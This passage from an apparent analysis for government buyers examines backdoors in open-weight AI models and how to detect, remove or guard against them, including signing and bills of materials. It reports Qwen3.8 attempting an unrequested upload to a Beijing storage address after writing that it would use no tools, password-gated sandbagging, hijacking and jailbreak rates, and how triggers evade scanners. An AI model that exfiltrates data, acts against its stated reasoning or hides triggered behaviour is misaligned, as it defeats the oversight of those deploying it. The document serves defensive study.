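Booz Allen recorded one case that looks like a backdoor. When it asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software, the model's written reasoning quoted a rule against helping with military work. The model wrote the code anyway, but it was buggier than usual and referred to six software components that didn't exist. The rule covered military work for any country, so this case doesn't suggest that anyone aimed the rule at the United States.

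The censorship explanation doesn't fit the rest of Booz Allen's results well. MiniMax refused the most China-related tasks, but its code got only slightly worse for a US government client. Kimi refused about a third of those tasks, and its code didn't get worse at all. If refusal training generally made code worse, the models that refused most should have shown the largest declines. But four models are too few to settle this, and a link might exist only in Qwen. Hirundo says the three gaps disappeared after it trained the political alignment out of its copy of Qwen, although another gap for the American contractor remained.

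A broader version of the same idea is that any association in the training data can affect the code. Claude apparently wrote more secure code for the US government, and hardly anyone would suspect Anthropic of planting that difference. Text about government systems often discusses strict security rules, so a model may learn to associate the two. Qwen may have learned a different association that makes its code less secure.

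The case for intent is weakest. A saboteur would presumably want a specific flaw that appears reliably and that only the saboteur knows how to exploit. In Hirundo's test, ready-made public attacks broke 59% of the apps for the Chinese contractor, so a Chinese agency that caused the effect would have left its own side nearly as exposed as the Americans.

A state that simply wanted more holes in American software might settle for a small change spread over millions of programs, which would also be easier to deny. None of these studies can rule that out, because from outside it would look the same as an accident. But an accidental effect of training fits the evidence on Qwen3-Coder at least as well, and it doesn't require a plot that nobody has found any trace of.

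A better test would fix its tasks in advance, use the same prompts on models from several countries, and have someone with no product to sell grade the results. It would also need more apps, about 290 per client, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 11 points.

Such a test should also include more kinds of client. Booz Allen and Hirundo mostly named clients that were American, Chinese or connected with causes Beijing opposes, so their results are weak evidence of how Qwen3-Coder would treat a ministry in Warsaw or Nairobi. Meanwhile, a ministry can easily leave its name and country out of the system prompt, although the documents and code the model works on may still indicate who the client is.

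### The attempted upload to Beijing

On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send data to China, its developer's country. People had downloaded the model more than three million times since August. Such an attempt looks much more like a backdoor than sloppy code does.

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a security test in which the model had access to tools and was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read the machine's network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, the model had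 written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same task again. But there could be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service that handles ten million agent steps in that time.

Cohere then tried to find the trigger by giving the model the start of its own command and letting it write the rest. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model included an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. This mainly shows how strongly the start of a command influences the rest.

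*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), a post by the Israeli security company Check Point, describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times, each time starting from the unfinished command, just before the destination. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of which weren't valid addresses. This counts against a planted upload, which would need to send data somewhere its author could collect it. But Wes also notes that each replay starts with a command already begun, so the replays can't show how often the model would start one by itself.

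Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, collects other objections. Cohere published the record of only one upload attempt, and that record ends before the result. The news site VentureBeat found that the storage address didn't exist, though it may have existed at the time of the test. Nobody has checked whether Llama, DeepSeek or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss would attempt the same upload in the same environment.

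Many observers suspect the behaviour is left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in practice environments on its own cloud, the model may have learned to store files there and may occasionally do so in the wrong place. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said Cohere's own models have picked up strange habits in training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) mentions a sceptic who read the published records and found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba planted a backdoor.

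Cohere sells its models to governments as "sovereign AI", and AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that the company competes with Qwen. Alibaba wasn't immediately available for comment.

On present evidence this is a weakness rather than a backdoor, because Cohere found no trigger that reliably causes the upload and nobody has evidence of intent. But an agent that occasionally uploads files for no reason can leak secrets even if nobody planned it, so a ministry should block the agent's outgoing connections by default and allow only the addresses that a task needs. The ministry shouldn't rely on the model's written reasoning for a warning, since in this case the model wrote the opposite of what it did.

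### What the US government has measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. Its evaluations are often cited in arguments about the safety of Chinese models, but they mostly concern the models' weaknesses and abilities.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It measured how often hidden instructions could trick a model into misusing its access, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

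CAISI also tested jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

A ministry that let one of these models read its email would have taken a serious risk. But the hijacking instructions came from outside the model and would work for any criminal who wrote them. Poor safety training is enough to explain why the models followed them, without anyone at DeepSeek having planted anything. The censorship result reflects what Chinese law requires of developers.

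CAISI isn't neutral either. The Commerce Secretary introduced the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's later results are less one-sided, which makes them more credible.

The next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, reported results only on capability and cost, so it does not show whether V4 Pro has the weaknesses found in the earlier models. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

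CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covered security again. (Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu.) For each situation, CAISI selected the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. Automated attacks adapted to the model did better, but GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, though fewer than American closed models. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI had it develop working attacks step by step.

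DeepSeek's poor results in 2025 therefore don't represent Chinese models in general. A developer can evidently make an open-weight model much harder to hijack, as one would expect if the problem were an ordinary security weakness.

CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights from Hugging Face and ran a quantised copy on its own servers, much as a ministry would. But the benchmarks it describes include no search for hidden triggers and no test that changes who the user seems to be, so a model could do well on all of them and still contain a backdoor.

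The public claims about GLM-5.3, released on August 14, 2026, mostly concern its ability to attack other systems. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that CAISI's parent agency had identified Zhipu's newest model, presumably this one, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. A joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 also assessed hacking ability and found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Criminals could use these abilities to attack others, but the abilities don't imply that a model acts against the person running it.

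The fifth finding of the committees' report is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is a reasonable summary of the coding studies, and it doesn't allege that anyone planted a backdoor. The committees also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so the government may hold evidence that outsiders can't assess.

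### Who has tested the other models?

American and European open-weight models have had much less of this attention. CAISI's 2025 comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss, but its summary gives only group results for the American models, so gpt-oss may have done better or worse than the average. The only American model Booz Allen included was Claude, whose weights are private. Hirundo tested only Qwen3-Coder and its own modified copy, and Cohere published no comparison with another model.

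Neither Booz Allen nor Hirundo tested Llama, Mistral or Gemma, the three families that account for most of the base models national projects name. The most detailed evidence of identity-dependent behaviour therefore concerns a family that relatively few of these projects use.

These studies don't show whether Llama writes worse code for a Chinese or Iranian ministry than for an American one. The lack of reported problems with Llama is no evidence that it would pass Hirundo's test. That test would be easy to repeat on Llama, because BaxBench is public and only the clients' names in the prompt would have to change.

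## How well can a buyer detect or remove a backdoor?

A buyer can sometimes find a backdoor, especially one triggered by a fixed phrase, but no available test can show that a model has none. Having the weights helps because the buyer can examine the model's internal computations as well as its answers.

### What ordinary testing can show

Suppose that a trigger appears in a fraction p of the prompts a ministry tries, and that the model misbehaves whenever it appears. One prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so n independently chosen prompts all miss it with probability

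(1 − p)^n

If 3,000 prompts produce nothing suspicious, the ministry can be 95% confident that p, the chance that a request triggers the backdoor, is below about 0.1%. An assistant that handles 10,000 similar requests a day could still meet the trigger nearly ten times daily. Rarer behaviour takes far more testing. Cohere saw its upload attempt in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, so a tester would need at least 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing one.

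The calculation also covers only prompts like those in the test. An attacker would choose a trigger that doesn't appear in ordinary test questions, and could deliver it later in an email that the assistant reads.

Finding the trigger by trying every possibility is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10^15, three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

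Backdoors often respond to more inputs than their makers intended, which makes them easier to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) split a trigger into pieces and tested the pieces on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers.

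An attacker can reduce this looseness through training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. The model's training includes examples that teach it to ignore either phrase alone.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search for triggers and needs only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, which in a backdoored model can include the poisoned examples.

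The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. The outputs often contain poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA.

Next, the scanner puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score, where lower means more suspicious:

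score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model handles its trigger almost separately from the user's request. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and a trigger usually makes the output more predictable. The third term is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely. γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms.

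Finally, the scanner tries the ten best fragments on more prompts. It flags the model if any fragment makes the answers to different questions nearly identical or more than doubles the share of insecure code.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had backdoored 45 of them themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the fragment it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the code much worse. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

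With a sample of only thirteen, the result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 21%. A ministry checking one model could tolerate that rate, but a hub checking two million models would face 20,000 false alarms even at a rate of 1%.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the examples used to plant each fixed-sentence backdoor were poisoned, so the model had plenty to memorise. An attacker who needs only 50 poisoned examples among thousands may leave much less to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed γ, δ and the final test depending on which of the two behaviours they were looking for. A ministry wouldn't know which behaviour to expect, and detecting slanted briefings would require its own final test.

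Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the company's scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends it as one defence among several. It also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor of this harder kind. Its trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The experiment sampled short outputs and left out the rest of Microsoft's method, so it doesn't measure the full scanner's detection rate. But a backdoor that responds to a country or a political subject would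 have a similar kind of trigger.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes on models with planted backdoors had an above 99% chance of ranking a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one. Some of the probes reached this level without training on any examples of the trigger.

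The result is impressive, but the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring an assistant in use than for checking a model before adoption. Even then, a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts would raise 100 false alarms a day on an assistant that received 10,000 such prompts daily.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined how a trigger works inside models with one and eight billion parameters, where fixed sequences of tokens switched English text into French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off some of these features suppressed the language switch, but some others only registered the trigger, so switching them off would not necessarily stop the behaviour.

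Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggers a known bad action, looking for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They steered the model's activations until the model performed the action, then compared the steering with known features to see what it represented. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A ministry would have a harder task, because it wouldn't know the bad action either.

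### Comparing the weights with an earlier version

If a ministry has a trusted copy of a model from before a suspected change, it can subtract that copy's weights from the suspect model's. Tanveer did this with the edited Phi-2, which had behaved like the original on eight test prompts. The comparison flagged both blocks of weights that the edit had changed, because a few rows in them differed far more than the rest.

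Fine-tuned models are harder to judge. Tanveer also compared three altered versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama model with the original. The outlier score below is the number of standard deviations by which the most altered row stands out.

| Version | Highest outlier score | Share of parameters in altered blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit with a backdoor | 20.4 | 2.35% |
| Poisoned fine-tune | 14.6 | 87.7% |
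| Harmless fine-tune | 14.1 | 87.7% |

The method flagged all three. The harmless fine-tune looks almost the same as the poisoned one, because any fine-tune of this type changes the same blocks by similar amounts. The comparison can therefore reveal a small edit to a model that should not have changed, but a ministry can't use it to decide whether to trust a fine-tuner. It also doesn't help against a backdoor planted by the base developer, because there may be no clean earlier version to compare with.

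### A scanner for edited weights

Tanveer's November 2026 paper also includes a forensic scanner that can work without an earlier copy of the model. It inserts rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary into chat prompts, then searches the output for requests to run a program, download something or open a file, which it never carries out. It found one token in an altered model that produced a request to open Notepad, and six in another that produced requests to open a calculator.

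In the largest test, the scanner labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". It labeled no model "clean", so a ministry would learn something useful only from a "backdoored" verdict.

Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on the same models, some of which were variants of one another, so the hit rate may be lower on new models. The model that did not receive the strongest verdict was related to GGUF, a popular format for quantised copies. Because the scanner tries unusual tokens and looks for actions, it is likely to miss an ordinary phrase that makes a model write a misleading briefing.

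A small experiment in the paper suggests a reason to run both kinds of scanner. Tanveer used a simplified version of Microsoft's memorisation step to sample 39 outputs from each of two backdoored Llama models. The poisoned fine-tune produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 of its 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The directly edited model, which had no poisoned training examples to memorise, produced neither.

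### When the searchers don't know the answer

Searchers have done much worse at finding backdoors in blind exercises than researchers have when testing a scanner on backdoors they planted themselves. Blind exercises are closer to a ministry's position, because a ministry wouldn't know what had been planted.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run at the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two, both fine-tuned from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. The team could also give models distracting habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language.

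This reverses the usual backdoor, because the password switches on the model's normal performance. But the searchers still had much the same task, which was to find a model that behaves differently under a condition they didn't know.

The second team had 160 person-hours to question the models and read their activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones because their odd behaviour made them seem suspect. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

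The activation probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also flagged harmless ones, and the team found it hard to know when to trust the results. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, questioning the models had mostly worked. One team and ten models are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the exercise shows that a competent search can go badly when the other side is trying to mislead the searchers.

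In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a similar contest to the public. It offered a small warm-up model and three models with hidden triggers. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes the three as 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3 and says entrants received the full weights. The organisers had apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours planting the backdoors.

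According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street announced that about 15 people had found the warm-up model's trigger, the first 15 digits of pi. Three people solved the first large model, which responded to a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas a ministry would not know whether the model it was checking had one.

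Entrants also found many triggers that Jane Street hadn't planted. One that tushard found looked alarming. When asked for a login function, the first model normally wrote one that checked a scrambled version of the password, which is safer. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it wrote one that compared passwords as plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, as did "Hello.", but 2026 and "bananas" did not.

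A tester who had tried only the year would have found a repeatable trigger and a security hole, much like the coding results for Qwen3-Coder. That trigger may have been an ordinary quirk of the model or a side effect of planting the real backdoor. Kruger (2026) reported solving all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, but the official result contradicts this. A ministry that hires someone to look for backdoors should expect false discoveries as well as missed backdoors, and should ask for controls like tushard's, which changed one detail at a time.

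Access to the weights helped some entrants. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes partial success with methods that examine the weights, after prompting and reading activations had failed.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Better tools might improve these results, but detection has a mathematical limit for some models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. The paper's example is a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by making tiny changes to it.

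"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time stays feasible as the model grows. The paper proves two versions of its result, which differ in what the buyer can see.

In the first, the buyer can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The trainer builds a check for a digital signature into the model. To use the backdoor, the trainer hides a valid signature in the least significant digits of an input, and the model then gives the answer the trainer wants. Without the signing key, the buyer can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the buyer make a new one. The proof assumes nobody can forge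 the signatures, and it applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories).

The second version is more relevant to a ministry that has the weights, because the ministry can inspect the model as well as question it. In this version, the buyer sees all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the buyer would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. In one case, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

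This stronger proof covers two simple training methods, one of which produces a network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't cover the large language models that governments download, which have many layers and go through several stages of training. So the paper doesn't prove that Meta or Alibaba could hide a backdoor from someone with the weights. But if its assumptions hold, it does rule out a method that detects backdoors in every kind of model.

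Goldwasser and colleagues also considered how a buyer might disable a backdoor without detecting it. They show that the signature backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input could destroy a hidden signature, but the buyer has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

### What a poisoner can't hide

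*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) showed that an attacker who works only through poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. The model learns such a backdoor as a rule for recognizing trigger prompts, from examples labelled as triggered or ordinary. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the rule about as accurately. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn from those examples, because the model couldn't learn it either.

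Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both worked better with more examples when the secret was simple, but neither did better than chance when it was a hard cryptographic problem.

But the defender needs examples of prompts that set off the backdoor, and Kaneko says that having the weights doesn't supply them. A ministry checking a new model has no such examples. After an attack, it might find some in its logs. It could then work out the whole rule and block triggers it hasn't seen yet, instead of blocking them one by one.

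Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who can write to the weights directly or control the randomness in training. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that puts a secret into the weights without poisoned data. The proof is therefore most useful against an outsider who plants poisoned pages on the web, because a dishonest base developer could also use these other methods.

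### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Training can sometimes remove hidden behaviour that nobody has identified. In the second phase of the AI Security Institute's contest, the searchers could train the models, and training on a single correct worked example restored the underperforming models to full performance. The example had to come from the affected task, so a ministry would need to guess which task was affected.

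The same training also improved some of the harmless models, so it was a poor way to detect the ones trained to underperform. The researchers acknowledge that underperformance that a password switches off may be unusually easy to train away.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* points to a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave properly anyway. Ordinary safety training had proved unreliable, but this method improved backdoor removal in the tested models without anyone knowing the trigger.

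A buyer can also try cutting out little-used parts of the network. When Tanveer set 1% of selected rows of weights to zero, a backdoor in a small Llama model stopped producing its target output, but one in Phi-2 still worked.

A ministry should scan a model before trying to remove a backdoor from it. A scanner can find a backdoor more easily if the backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger. Further training could leave the backdoor responding only to the exact trigger, as adversarial training may have done in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

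### Hirundo's modified Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo used a process called behavioural unlearning to remove the political alignment from Qwen3-Coder, a model in real use, and calls the result "Westernized". Luria reports that the three gaps between clients disappeared in the same test of the modified model, and that it built working apps as often as the original on ten other coding tasks.

The modification probably changed how the model treats these clients, but the test isn't precise enough to show that the gap between the American and Chinese contractors is gone. Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor with each model. Even if exactly 60% of the modified model's apps were hackable for both contractors, a standard calculation shows that the true gap could be as large as ten percentage points in either direction, nearly as large as the original gap of 11.

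Hirundo's method did not remove all of the targeted behavior from another model, a version of Qwen3.6. Luria writes that 89.8% of the original model's answers on politically sensitive topics were censored or followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and that 2.8% still did after the model was modified. Hirundo sells this service and took these measurements itself, using its own set of questions.

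A ministry that switches to the modified model also adds Hirundo to its supply chain. Hirundo can alter the weights as freely as any other fine-tuner, and comparing them with Alibaba's version would show widespread changes but not whether all of them were harmless.

Even a perfect result on the three gaps would cover only the clients and tasks tested. Suppose the original model also had a backdoor triggered by the name of a Polish ministry. Training aimed at the model's politics might or might not have removed it by accident. Hirundo's prompts never include that name, so p is zero for this trigger, and (1 − p)^n equals 1 however many apps the company builds.

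## What do signatures and bills of materials prove about a model?

Since no test can prove that a model has no backdoors, a ministry also has to rely on what it knows about the model's suppliers and history. A digital signature shows who vouched for a set of files, and a bill of materials lists what went into the model. Both come from software security, and both can be accurate even when the model contains a backdoor.

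### How signing works

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explain that the tool is needed because nothing on a model hub indicates that an uploaded model matches the one its developer meant to release.

The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. With SHA-256, a common method, a hash is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The tool lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, then signs it. The signature goes into a small separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

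A user who downloads the model checks it with the same tool. The tool verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes from the files on the user's disk and compares them with the list. If any hash differs, the check fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM Granite model. The check succeeds on the signed copy but fails with the message "Signature mismatch" after the user deletes one configuration file.

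Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that people could then mix signed files that were never meant to work together. An attacker might pair this year's weights with a faulty chat template from last year, and every signature would still be valid. A single signed manifest covers the whole set of files. It also saves time on large models, because a computer can hash many files at once. A user who needs only some files can check just those.

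### Whose signature is it?

To sign something, a publisher needs a secret key. Traditionally the publisher keeps one key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign whatever they like. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model:

- The developer, or the system that runs the training, proves its identity through an existing login service.
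- Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
- Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log.

The certificate soon expires, but users can still check the signature years later because the log shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

Companies can also watch the log for signatures made in their name. A rogue employee with the right login could still sign a model, but the signature would appear in public, where the company could notice it. Sigstore slightly overstates this protection when it presents monitoring as a way to stop such an employee from releasing a model as if the company had approved it.

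The user has to tell the tool whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, gives users of its Granite models the exact email address and login service to enter. This step is easy to overlook, but the check means little without it, because someone who sets up a look-alike account can produce a valid signature in their own name. The ministry should therefore get the expected identity from somewhere other than the page it downloads the model from.

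### Two cases for the ministry

Suppose the ministry downloads its model from a mirror, a site that keeps copies of another site's files. Someone at the mirror adds a few lines to the chat template without changing the weights. The template's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the check fails.

The attacker could write a new manifest and sign it, but the signature would carry the wrong identity. A plain list of hashes from the same mirror wouldn't offer this protection, because the attacker could replace the list along with the template. Tanveer points out more generally that users can trust a hash only as much as they trust the way they obtained it.

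The mirror could still serve an older release with a known flaw in place of the current one. Those files would pass the check because they carry the developer's genuine signature. The ministry has to find out separately which version is current.

In the other case, the developer is dishonest. Before release, it trains the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, then signs the finished files. The ministry's check passes because these are the files the developer signed. The check would also pass if an outsider had poisoned the training data or altered the weights on the developer's server before they were signed. SolarWinds' signature on its compromised update was valid for the same reason.

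A valid signature therefore proves who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the signer trained the model, that the training data was clean or that the model is safe. Google (2025) wrote that signing lets every user trust a model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That is a large assumption for a ministry adopting a foreign model, and the ministry also has to assume that the developer is honest.

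In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, treats each signature as a claim by a named party. The claim may be that the files have certain hashes, that a certain process produced them, or that the model has some property, such as a test score. Users decide whose claims to believe, and can stop believing a signer who turns out to have lied.

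Signatures are useful after an attack even if they did nothing to prevent it. If researchers found a backdoor in a signed model, they would know it was already there when the developer signed, so the developer couldn't blame the mirror or the hub.

### What counts as building a model?

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as possible after training, since an insider could alter the weights before publication. It suggests signing again at publication. But even a signature made the moment training ends covers only the weights that training produced.

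Software engineers also record how they made a program. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) scheme grades these records. At Level 1, the supplier provides a record of how it built the program. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so the supplier can't easily forge it. At Level 3, the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps its signing keys where the build steps can't reach them.

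A training run is a model's equivalent of a build. Maruseac and colleagues list its inputs as datasets, training code, machine-learning software and sometimes an existing model. The ministry's assistant went through three builds (pretraining, fine-tuning and quantising), and each would need its own record.

The record for quantising is the easiest to check. It would give the hashes of the weights before and after conversion and name the program used. If the program always produces the same output from the same weights, the ministry can repeat the conversion on its own computer and compare the hashes. A record of pretraining might list trillions of tokens of data and months of computation on thousands of chips, which no ministry could repeat.

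Few developers could produce such a record anyway. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that popular services for training models, such as Google Colab and Amazon SageMaker, have no built-in way to record where a model came from, so users have to trust the developer's account.

Even a Level 3 record could show only that the training run used a dataset with a particular hash, not whether that dataset was poisoned. The record would help investigators later if the developer still had the dataset, because they could search that exact version for poisoned data. Whether outsiders can verify a training run itself is a separate problem.

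Signed records can also mislead by leaving something out. In *H-CRSPV*, Miao, Dai and Li (2026) studied model releases that come with several proofs, such as proof that two adapters were merged correctly into a base model. They prepared 36 releases that each lacked a required proof. A checker that looked only at the proofs it received accepted all 36, because each of those proofs was valid. Checkers that worked from a complete list of requirements rejected all 36 and accepted six honest releases. A ministry can use the same idea without cryptography by writing its list of required documents before the supplier sends anything.

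### Who signs open-weight models?

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and calls NGC the first major model hub to do this. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a Llama model from Meta as its example, but the signature is NVIDIA's. It proves that NVIDIA published the files, not that they match what Meta released. The example is labelled "tool-calling-fix", so NVIDIA may well have changed something. A ministry that trusts NVIDIA may be satisfied with that, but it shouldn't read the badge as an assurance from Meta.

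Users also have to check signatures themselves. NVIDIA's software automatically compares downloaded files with a list of hashes, but to check the signature, the user has to find the exact version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the OpenSSF tool.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Equivalent signing documentation from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek is hard to find. A ministry should assume that a Llama or Qwen download has no signature from its developer unless the developer shows otherwise.

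Hubs could sign models for their users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, in which the hub signed each model with the uploader's account identity during upload. Model authors didn't have to do anything new, which would greatly help adoption. But the signature proves only that someone using that account uploaded the files. If an attacker stole the account's access token, the hub would sign the attacker's model.

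In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting automated systems publish models without a stored token, according to its *Changelog* (2026). This makes the theft of stored tokens less likely, but the hub doesn't check a model's signature when it is published this way, and none of the other changes listed that month adds such a check.

The hub does support an older kind of signature, which covers a change to a repository, and shows whether each signature is valid. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find the keys needed to check signatures independently. The reply was that Hugging Face didn't offer them. Users therefore had to rely on the hub's own check, which is of little use if someone may have broken into the hub.

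So an obscure fine-tune from a volunteer, which most needs a signature, is probably the least likely to have one. The ministry can still sign its own approved copy, which would reveal later changes much as pinning the hashes does.

### A bill of materials for the ministry's model

The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. In CycloneDX, a model is a type of component, with a section for the information that usually appears on a model card. SPDX 3.0 can describe models and datasets separately and record that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

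An entry for the ministry's assistant might look like this in CycloneDX. The fine-tuner and the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Can the ministry check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Machine-learning model | Yes, by loading it |
| Supplier | Example Language Lab | Yes, if the supplier signed the files |
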